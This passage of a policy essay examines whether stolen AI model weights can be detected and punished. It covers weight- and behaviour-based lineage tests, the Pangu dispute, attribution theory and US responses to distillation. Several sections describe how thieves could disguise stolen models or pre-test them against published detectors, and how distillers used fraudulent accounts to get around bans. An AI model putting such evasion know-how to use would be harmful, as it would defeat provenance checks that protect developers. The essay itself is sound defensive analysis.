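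Training also leaves traces that nobody planted, and these can identify models that developers released or lost years ago. Most recent research is about these traces.

### Comparing the weights

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents MDIR, a method that needs both models' weights but doesn't have to run either model. It starts with the embedding matrix, a table that converts each token into a row of numbers. What each column comes to represent depends on the random numbers from which training started. Further training changes the values but mostly preserves this arrangement, so a derivative inherits it, while a model trained from a different random start has a different arrangement.

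MDIR takes the tokens that both models share and calculates the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. It then finds the reordering of columns closest to that rotation. The closeness is a number *c*, which equals the number of columns *n* for an exact copy and is small for unrelated models. The last step estimates how likely a value as high as *c* would be if the two models had independent random starts:

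ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2

The term ln(*n*!) corrects for searching every possible reordering, since a long enough search will always find some resemblance. For a model with 896 columns, the term is about 5,199, so any *c* below about 102 is no evidence. Above that, the probability falls extremely fast.

Zhang and Goldstein tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with 896 columns. They deleted its token table, gave it a different vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, too low to show anything. After 3.3 billion, it was 179.6, which gives a *p* of about 10 to the power of −4,750. The rest of the network had kept the old arrangement, and training aligned the new table with it.

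The method also recognised models that their developers had pruned, fine-tuned or expanded into larger ones. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the weights themselves to the token tables of two models, the models' scores on a multiple-choice exam fell almost to chance, but *c* stayed above 99% of its maximum. On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, they compared MDIR with four other methods at thresholds that let 1% of unrelated pairs match:

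| Method | What it compares | Derivatives detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the models respond to small changes during training | 37.4% |
| REEF | Activations | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Weights | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Weights, starting with the token table | 100% |

MDIR's inventors produced these results themselves, on models that nobody had tried to disguise in the ways MDIR is designed to undo. The tiny *p* rules out independent random starts, but two models that began from the same random numbers count as related even if neither company took anything from the other. MDIR also can't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third. And a probability of 10 to the power of −4,750 doesn't account for much likelier mistakes, such as a mislabelled file.

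Thakur and Khoury's method uses the later layers instead. Each layer of a modern language model adds a correction to a running signal, and the matrices that compute the correction can be multiplied into one. These products share a pattern across all trained models, so the method subtracts it and compares the remainders layer by layer. The average similarity is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The method separated derivatives from other models perfectly (an AUC of 1) in two sets of experiments, one on simple networks and one on language models of about 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In a test on public models, it correctly distinguished three models related to Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models with the same design. It works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width, so it can't test a thief's model with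 a different layout.

### Comparing the answers

If the suspect is available only through an online service, the investigator must work from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a test of descent for this situation. The developer picks a random pair of tokens and searches for a prompt that makes its own model slightly more likely to start its answer with one than the other. The gap must be small, because near-ties differ from one model to another. But both tokens must be much more likely than any other, or a little fine-tuning could make a third token the most likely.

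The developer repeats this for many pairs, gives the prompts to the suspect, and measures how consistently it shows the same preferences. The threshold for a match is set using models that don't descend from the developer's. Some services report the probability of each token, which the investigator can compare directly. Otherwise, the investigator sends each prompt repeatedly and counts the responses.

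Hu and colleagues tested this on five base models, 463 versions with further training and 230 quantized versions, and report high detection rates with false positives near zero. The derivatives that the test missed had mostly lost much of their general ability, which is reassuring because a thief wants a model that still works. However, the people who made the derivatives were customising public models and had no reason to hide the models' origins.

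Much simpler questions can identify an unaltered model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats some unusual answers of its own. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, and 96 answers raised this to 98.4%. Accuracy fell by 6 to 16 percentage points when a service added its own instructions before the user's question.

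These figures come from choosing among 94 known models, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model descends from one of them. In Bruckner's tests of 165 models (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026), simple answers revealed a model's identity much better than its ancestry. Bruckner checked whether a service was running the model it claimed by comparing its answers with a reference sample. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where misses and false positives are equally common. When Bruckner used the answers to guess a model's family, only 59.5% of the guesses were right, against 18.4% by chance.

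### Descent and distillation

A distilled model may behave like its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury's experiments included nine such students, trained from random initial weights, and none scored as related to its teacher. A weight test can therefore distinguish a stolen model from one distilled through a rival's public service. The difference matters to a government deciding how to respond, because distillation may violate a contract but doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems.

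Tests based on behaviour blur the difference between copying a model's weights and learning from its outputs. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when a single word reverses the meaning of a sentence. In its main comparison, related models score above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. The paper also tests FuseLLM-7B, which has the weights of Llama-2 but learned only from the output probabilities of two other models. A direct comparison of weights gave 0.9997 for Llama-2 and almost zero for the other two, while AttnDiff gave 0.996 and about 0.79. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a success because they want to find every model that contributed, but the high scores for the other two models would mislead someone investigating weight theft.

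Models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same text. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the 20 most likely next words that 32 models gave for each of 250 prompts. Average similarity was 0.48 between models with identical training data but no shared weights, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 between models with no documented connection. The two highest averages are based on only three pairs each, and the gap between them nearly disappears after a correction for common vocabulary. Still, these results undermine any claim that similar answers prove that one model descends from another, especially as competing developers train on much of the same public text.

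Some models get their starting weights from one model, their parent, and are trained on answers from another, their teacher. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took weights published by Alibaba and Meta and trained them further on answers from its own R1 model. A weight test would connect each of these "R1 distillations" to Alibaba or Meta, not to DeepSeek. When Wu and colleagues compared answers to find the parents of five of them, the true parent was always among the top two candidates but came first only once. In one case, the top candidate was another R1 distillation, which had the same teacher but a different parent.

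### How much a match proves

The chance that a matching model is a derivative of the stolen one depends on the test's error rates and on how likely it was to be one before the test. Suppose investigators screen 10,000 models, 100 of which are derivatives. If the test detects 95% of derivatives and wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, it will match 95 derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. Only 95 of the 194 matches are correct, so a matching model has about a 49% chance of being a derivative.

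| Chance of descent before the test | False-positive rate | Chance of descent after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

The detection rate is 95% in every row. Raising it to 100% in the second row would increase the result only from 49% to 50%, whereas cutting false positives to a tenth would nearly double the result. Other evidence helps just as much by raising the starting chance. If network logs record a large file leaving the developer's servers, and a company with no record of strong models releases one six months later, the starting chance is far above 1%.

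A second test can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, matches on both raise the chance from 49% to about 99%. Two tests of a model's answers are unlikely to be independent, because the same overlap in training data can fool both. A test of answers followed by a test of weights is a much better combination.

The 1% false-positive rate is hard to establish. Thakur and Khoury set their threshold at the highest score among *n* independently trained models, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 1/(*n* + 1). With the seven unrelated models in their LLaMA-2 test, the guaranteed maximum is one in eight, even though the test made no mistakes. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 independent models with the same number of layers and the same width. A frontier model with a secret design may have no suitable comparison models. MDIR avoids this problem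 by calculating its probability from theory, which is a strong reason to prefer it where the weights are available.

### How far disguise lowers reliability

A thief who expects a test can try to defeat it, and published results suggest that success depends heavily on which test the investigator uses. Some changes alter a model's weights without changing its behaviour. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, such changes weakened or defeated older ways of comparing weights but did not affect their own score, which was designed to ignore these changes. Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR detects many changes of this kind but might miss some combinations.

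Tests of behaviour are easier to disturb. Parikh cites an experiment in which a minor change on the provider's side cut a test's score for detecting clones from 0.978 to 0.547. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compare how models react internally to harmful and harmless requests. They matched all 76 derivatives in their main test to the right family, with typical similarities of about 0.7 to 0.99. Removing a model's safety training lowered the similarity to about 0.5, and one heavily pruned model scored only about 0.3 against its relatives. Unrelated models stayed below 0.1, so even these lower scores were useful evidence of shared lineage.

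Researchers or hobbyists made all these disguises. An intelligence service could try its altered model against every published test before letting anyone see it, so the tests would probably catch the thieves that matter most less often than the published detection rates suggest. A developer could keep some tests secret, which would make it harder for the thief to prepare and leave it less sure of escaping detection. But other governments would have less reason to trust a result they couldn't reproduce.

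### Published, online or secret

An investigator has the best chance when the suspect model's weights are published, because anyone can download them and run MDIR or a similar test. The bigger obstacle is that the comparison also needs the developer's own weights, which the developer is trying to keep secret. MDIR compares only one pair of matrices at a time, so the developer could show a trusted laboratory its token table and withhold the rest. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that a published fingerprint came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights, but the design is so far theoretical.

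A stolen model behind an online service can still be recognisable if the thief runs it more or less unchanged. Parikh checked 96 services offering 13 open models, for a total of $7.20, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One service advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was running Google's Gemma 4. The model's self-reported name and the way the service billed for text both confirmed this.

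The evidence is weaker when the company has altered the model. The US company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Bruckner and Parikh independently found that its answers were closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and in Parikh's data each was the other's nearest match. Parikh says this similarity doesn't show that one model derives from the other. The similarity would justify asking Writer for the weights, but a foreign government's laboratory could refuse such a request.

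Investigators have no weights or answers to examine when a model is used in secret. An intelligence service could run stolen weights on its own computers to write malware or analyse intercepted messages, and a state laboratory could use them to speed up its research. Unless a defector, a spy or a leak provides a copy, lineage forensics contributes nothing to *q*. The most valuable models may well be used in secret, because a thief could have as much reason to keep its best model for internal use as the companies the SL5 Task Force has in mind.

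Outsiders' access to a stolen model can matter more than the accuracy of their tests. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of ever examining the model. A test that detects 95% of derivatives then gives them a 9.5% chance of recognising it, and a perfect test raises that only to 10%. Doubling the chance of access while keeping the 95% test raises it to 19%. Better tests will do little to deter a thief who never intends to show anyone the model.

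### The Pangu dispute

A dispute in July 2025 shows how much people can still disagree about a model's origin even when both sets of weights are available. Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that the model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published those weights, so the accusation was that Huawei had used them without credit and misreported how it built its model.

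The method, listed as PDF in the LeaFBench comparison, uses four matrices in each layer that control how the model attends to earlier words. It calculates the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model, and the score is the correlation between the curves of two models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had expanded the smaller model into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

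Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as The Star reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The company's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025), describes a new way of dividing the experts into groups. This doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can put old weights into a new design.

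The accusers also pointed to a line in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to TMTPost (2025). Huawei replied that it had used open-source code in line with the relevant rules. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but companies often adapt open-source code for models they train themselves, so it is only weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights.

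The statistical evidence is stronger than the copyright notice but has clear weaknesses. Each curve has only one point per layer, a few dozen in all, and smooth curves with so few points can look alike by chance. Twelve models are also too few to show that unrelated pairs score above 0.9 less than 1% of the time. In Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison, PDF detected 99.2% of derivatives with 1% false positives, but *Who Built This Model?* (2026) found that PDF gave high scores even to models of independent origin. Both findings can be true, because a method may rank related models above unrelated ones in one collection and fail in another. The 0.927 score was a good reason to investigate further, but it can't support Yoon and colleagues' additional claim that Huawei staff probably knew of misconduct.

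The accusers' anonymity made the claim harder to assess. TMTPost reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, and The Decoder noted that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it. Neither fact affects the calculation, which anyone with the two files could repeat. But Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models of "unclear origin" in a February 2026 version of their paper.

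Huawei could have answered the charge more convincingly by letting outsiders examine copies of the model saved early in training. Early copies of a model trained from scratch produce nonsense because its weights start out random, while early copies of an upcycled model can already write fluently. A state accused of stealing a rival's weights could refuse such an inspection on national security grounds whether or not it was guilty, and a guilty state would have strong reason to refuse.

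## From a matching model to a punished state

Even when nobody disputes that a model derives from stolen weights, a government still has to identify the thief and decide to punish them. In the thief's inequality, *q* is the product of the chances of detection, attribution and punishment.

Suppose these chances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, *q*, is 0.2, as in the earlier worked example. The table below shows how *q* changes as each chance varies. Security is as weak as in that example, so *P* must exceed $9.8 billion divided by *q*.

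| Invented case | Detection | Attribution | Penalty | *q* | *P* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | $49bn |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $24.5bn |
| Perfect attribution | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $39.2bn |
| Certain penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | $24.5bn |
| Perfect detection, reluctant government | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | $122.5bn |

Perfect detection doubles *q*, but the thief still has a 60% chance of escaping punishment. A government that always carried out its threats would achieve the same improvement without better tests. If it rarely carries them out, *q* stays very low even with perfect tests.

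The figure for perfect detection is also optimistic, because it assumes that investigators can trace the newly detected thefts as easily as the others. A thief who disguises a stolen model well has probably hidden the break-in well too. If investigators can attribute only a fifth of the additional cases, perfect detection raises *q* to 0.25, not 0.4. If the thief uses the model in secret and outsiders have only a 9.5% chance of ever recognising it, as in the earlier illustration, then with the same chances of attribution and penalty, *q* is below 0.04.

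### What a match leaves open

A lineage test can identify which model was copied but not who stole it, because the weights contain no record of who has held the file. Suppose a company releases a model, and a comparison of weights proves that it derives from an American developer's secret model. The company's government may have stolen the weights, but other explanations fit the result equally well.

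The company may have bought the weights from criminals. It would then hold stolen property, but its government may have known nothing about the sale, and the criminals may work from another country. The lineage test would give the same score whoever the seller was, but payment records or intercepted messages could show who sold the weights.

The weights may instead have come from a public leak. Once someone posts the file anonymously, thousands of people can download it, and a derivative shows only that the company was one of them. Dates can help, because a model that was on sale before the leak must have another origin. But a state that has stolen weights could also post them itself, to create an innocent explanation for its own copy. It would lose its exclusive use of the model, so this tactic would suit a state that fears punishment more than it values exclusivity.

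An insider may also have supplied the weights. Network logs would then record an authorised employee doing something that looks like work, and the employee may not know who received the file. RAND warns that a recruiter can pose as anyone. Even an employee who confessed fully could therefore name the wrong country.

A developer could plant a different fingerprint in each copy of its weights. If the fingerprint survived, a match would show which copy had leaked, and so which building or team to investigate. It wouldn't show which state was behind the theft.

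Investigators rely on evidence from the break-in itself to connect an intrusion to a government. FireEye, an American security company, describes how its analysts do this in *Redline Drawn* (2016), its report on hacking from China. They consider what resources an operation needed, whether its tools are distinctive, and what data the hackers wanted. They also look for slips, such as the language settings in malicious software or the hours the hackers kept. The company says it never finds a "smoking gun" and has to accumulate many pieces of evidence over time.

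Identifying the hackers' country doesn't settle whether its government sent them. FireEye had strong indications that the 72 groups in its study were based in China or supported Chinese interests, but it doubted that the state directed them all to the same degree. The Chinese groups it describes range from military units to contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

Intruders can delete or fake such evidence, but they can't change the developer's original weights. Investigators can therefore use a lineage match to discover a theft that the developer never noticed and to decide which systems to examine. This helps with attribution, though the match may come months after the intruders have removed their traces.

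A government could avoid part of the problem by punishing the use of stolen weights as well as the theft. It would then have to prove that a company's model was derived from stolen weights and that the company knew they were stolen, but not who broke in. Criminals would find stolen weights harder to sell, and companies that want foreign customers would have a reason to refuse them. The threat would do much less to deter an intelligence service that steals weights for its own use.

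### When better attribution weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that states don't always steal less when their victims get better at detecting theft. The paper is about cyberattacks in general, but its mathematical model suits weight theft well.

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it weighs the gain against the risk of retaliation. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence about what happened. This evidence can mislead in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack when there was none. In a detection failure, it misses a real attack. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker. The defender gains by punishing the guilty party and loses by punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates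 only when it is sure enough of who attacked.

If the harm that retaliation does to the attacker counts as 1, an attacker strikes when its gain *x* satisfies

*x* > Σ (*a* − *n*)*r*

The sum runs over all possible signals. For each one, *a* is the chance of that signal if the attacker strikes, *n* is its chance if nobody strikes, and *r* is the chance that the defender punishes this attacker in response. Deterrence therefore depends on how much an attack *increases* the risk of punishment, so a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

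The defender's confidence depends partly on which attackers it already suspects. If one state becomes more aggressive, it becomes the natural suspect whenever the attacker's identity is unclear, so other states can also attack more and let it take the blame. American authorities say Russia's military intelligence agency used this tactic in 2018, when it attacked the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a plausible culprit because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

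In the model, deterrence always gets stronger when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and correctly identifies who carried them out. It also gets stronger when the defender detects more attacks of every kind and remains equally good at telling the attackers apart. However, the defender can benefit from missing an attack that it couldn't have attributed firmly enough to punish, because detecting such attacks makes the same evidence less convincing when another state is guilty.

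For the same reason, detecting more attacks can backfire when the attackers are especially hard to identify. Baliga and colleagues give an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Each is equally likely to get an opportunity, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. Iran then improves its detection of Israeli attacks:

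| Attack | Iran misses it | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. When the evidence looks Israeli, Iran can be 76% sure that Israel is guilty, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. When the evidence looks Saudi, Iran can be certain that Saudi Arabia is guilty.

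After the improvement, Iran detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss now look Saudi. If the two states kept attacking at the same rates, evidence that looked Saudi would have a 62% chance of coming from Israel and a 38% chance of coming from Saudi Arabia, so Iran could no longer punish either state for it. Saudi Arabia would therefore attack at every opportunity, and more of the evidence that looked Israeli would come from Saudi attacks. Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt would fall to 62% in those cases too, so it would stop retaliating altogether, and both states would attack whenever they could.

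A search for stolen models could go wrong in the same way. Companies in one country might openly sell models built on weights that their government stole, while a second government keeps the weights it steals hidden. A stolen model on sale in the first country would then be good evidence against that country's government. But better tests might also find the second government's stolen weights, in products from companies in the first country that bought the weights through intermediaries. Officials could then no longer tell which government stole a model they find on sale there, and they may stop punishing thefts that they could previously attribute.

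This harm arises only if officials mix up the new discoveries with the old ones. If they can recognise cases where the thief is unknown and keep them separate, nobody's risk of punishment changes, so finding these copies neither strengthens nor weakens deterrence. To strengthen deterrence, investigators also need the logs, payment records or intelligence that show who took the weights.

Refining evidence that is already good enough to justify retaliation can also backfire. In another example, the United States watches for North Korean attacks. Real attacks seem to come from North Korean servers 75% of the time, but the same evidence appears 25% of the time when there has been no attack. North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees this evidence.

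American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of its attacks. The United States always retaliates when analysts find the snippet, but only a third of the time when they don't, because officials reason that a real North Korean attack might well have contained it. North Korea responds by attacking at 33% of its opportunities.

Weight comparisons could have the same effect as the snippet. If they weren't possible, a government might punish a theft based on network logs and a sudden improvement in a rival's models. Once officials know that a comparison could settle whether the weights were stolen, they may hesitate to act without one, and they can't make one if the thief never releases the weights.

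Officials could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what other evidence is enough. In the model, every attacker attacks less if the defender can commit to a retaliation policy beforehand. Under the best policy, the defender may retaliate less when the evidence is particularly ambiguous, and it concentrates on the states that are easiest to deter, which aren't necessarily the most aggressive. Giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of a harsher one.

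These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Improving that evidence in secret can only help the defender. The model also assumes that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure who is guilty, so we can't use it to estimate how often a real government would punish a powerful rival. Two episodes in US-China relations provide some evidence about that.

### Indictments and the 2015 agreement

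In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant accused a unit of the Chinese army of stealing companies' intellectual property for years. China denied it. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel with crimes related to commercial cyber espionage. President Obama authorised sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and by September the press was reporting that his administration might use them against China. On 25 September he and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised that neither government would hack companies to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help others do so.

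FireEye examined the Chinese groups' activity before and after the agreement and found 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

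The agreement can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. The timing fits the indictments better. Exposure also seems to have had little effect on its own, because fourteen months after Mandiant published its accusation, the monthly count was still above 70.

However, Xi was reorganising the Chinese military at the same time and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye attributes the decline to these reforms as well as to public exposure and American pressure. NDTV reports that its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, also cited several factors, including embarrassment over the 2013 report and the indictments. Mandia had founded the firm that wrote that report, which gave him some incentive to think it mattered.

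Hackers who become harder to detect can seem less active. FireEye's figures cover only the intrusions it could observe, mainly through its customers. After a report in late 2014 exposed a tool one group relied on, the group developed replacements, some with features to avoid detection. Another group kept breaking into chemical companies with the same tools as before. FireEye concluded that the remaining threat was "more focused, calculated, and still successful".

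Later American findings suggest that any improvement was temporary. In a March 2018 report on China's technology practices, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) accused China of violating the agreement, according to Mitchell (2018) in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. That November, the USTR said China's cyber theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

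The USTR's findings helped justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so the agency had an interest in emphasising violations. The tariffs did penalise China, but cyber theft was only one of four issues in the investigation behind them, according to a Congressional Research Service memo. When a penalty comes years later and responds to several complaints at once, a thief has little idea how much punishment one more theft would bring.

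On the most favourable reading, criminal charges and a credible threat of sanctions cut China's commercial hacking by about 90% for around two years. That would be a great success against ordinary trade-secret theft, but less reassuring for frontier weights, because a state that gives up most of its operations will probably keep the most valuable ones.

The agreement also left a large gap because it prohibited theft for economic advantage but not spying for national security. FireEye often saw hackers take data that could serve both purposes, such as navigation technology. Frontier weights can also serve both, so a state could steal them and still claim to have kept its promise.

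### The response to distillation in 2026

Distillation is a more recent test of whether the United States will punish Chinese companies for taking capabilities from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its models (Sokhansanj 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Other American developers reported similar campaigns.

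The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, which said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. It promised to share information with developers, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, pointed out that the memorandum specified no penalties or enforcement plans. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

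The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is more specific. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list of them. Officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The president could also freeze their property under American jurisdiction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 in April, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and get the president's signature.

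Just Security defends this discretion because a president who can postpone sanctions can offer to drop them if a company stops, whereas automatic sanctions leave nothing to bargain with. This argument works well for distillation, which companies must repeat to keep up with each new American model. It is weaker for stolen weights because nobody could check whether the thief had kept a promise to delete its copy. With less to gain from bargaining afterwards, a government has more reason to commit to a penalty in advance, as Baliga and colleagues recommend.

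On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports both statements.

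The NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Saying that the government probably knew what the companies were doing is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

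The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. This may be only a mistake, and it doesn't disprove the wider accusation. But the accused can use such mistakes to cast doubt on everything else, particularly when the agencies don't publish the underlying evidence.

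Several supporters of a tough response also worry about the evidence. Fedasiuk notes that it had so far come from the victims' own forensics, and he wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or a similar body, to be able to verify an attack independently. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that the bill's public list could harm companies that the government wrongly identifies. She proposes that the government publish a summary of the evidence against each company, even if it has to keep its sources secret. These safeguards would take time, but they would make it easier for allies to support a penalty.

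### What followed the accusations

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The companies had suffered bad publicity and faced the threat of sanctions. The September advisory recommended that developers look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. These measures all make distillation harder, so they are forms of deterrence by denial.

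A more damaging restriction took effect on 19 November, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences that limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

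But the rule is meant to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power, not to punish particular companies for distillation. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, it burdens Chinese AI companies whether or not they have done anything wrong. A company that can't escape a restriction by behaving well has no added reason to do so. The rule may still be good policy for other reasons, and it makes distilled answers less useful to a company that lacks the chips to train on them.

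Developers' own defences seem to have had a more direct effect. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. This is one anonymous account, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. In the spring, Just Security had argued that private defences alone couldn't change the companies' incentives. If the account is right, those defences had at least made distillation harder before the government sanctioned anyone for it.

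That success may not last. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways despite the accusations and threats.

Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' account of talks with American officials in July. The state-run China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) six days after Bessent's threat. The officials are right that the technique is common. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had done some distillation of OpenAI's models and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Fedasiuk adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot have made important advances of their own, so distillation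 doesn't explain all their progress. But this defence doesn't address the more serious accusation that the companies used false identities to get around bans.

### How far this carries over to stolen weights

A government would have a much stronger legal case against someone who stole weights than against a distiller. Sokhansanj explains that copyright and patents don't cover what distillers take, and that a developer will struggle to claim an answer as a trade secret when any customer could obtain it. American computer crime law may apply when distillers use false accounts to get around a ban, but it generally doesn't punish someone just for violating a website's terms of service. A developer's weights are a secret file on a private system, so none of these difficulties would protect someone who broke in and copied them.

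Distillation and weight theft also leave different evidence. A distiller has to send its questions to the developer, which can study the accounts, payments and patterns of use, even if intermediaries hide the customer's identity. A weight thief may leave no such trail. But if investigators can get the suspect's weights, a good comparison of weights is much stronger evidence of copying than similar answers are. The United States might therefore find distillation easier to detect but weight theft easier to prove.

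The accused would probably also differ from the six companies, which want customers and investors abroad and, in most cases, have a public reputation to protect. An intelligence service that uses stolen weights in secret has no customers to lose and no product to ban. Sanctions would have to target the wider state or companies that may not have taken part, which makes them harder to justify and more likely to provoke retaliation.

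Some obstacles to punishment apply equally to both. American companies rely on cheap Chinese models, and Fedasiuk quotes the chief executive of Nvidia saying that they should "absolutely" use those that beat American rivals on price. Just Security expects sanctions to create difficulties for American cloud providers and for companies that have built products on Chinese models. If a Chinese company released a model built on stolen weights, American businesses might be using it before investigators had finished testing it, and would then have reason to oppose sanctions. Diplomacy can also delay punishment, because a government that wants a successful summit has a reason to postpone a confrontation. President Trump was due to visit China three weeks after the White House issued NSTM-4.

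Slow punishment favours the thief. Anthropic made its accusation in February, and by mid-October the government had still not sanctioned any of the companies over distillation. Algorithms improve so quickly that a stolen model could lose much of its value before any penalty arrived, but the thief would already have benefited from it when it was worth most.

The United States would probably respond faster and more harshly to a proven theft of weights than it did to distillation, because theft is a clearer and more serious offence. But a foreign government deciding whether to steal weights has no public case of a proven theft to learn from. If it judges by what happened to the six companies, it will think punishment is unlikely, even if American officials privately intend to respond much more severely.

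## Harms that detection cannot undo

A thief who doubts that punishment will follow may steal the weights anyway, and some of the damage will then be permanent. The main argument for deterrence by denial starts there:

1. Nobody can recall copied weights.
2. Some harms come before anyone detects the theft.
3. Some thieves do not fear the penalty.
4. For those harms, therefore, only prevention protects.

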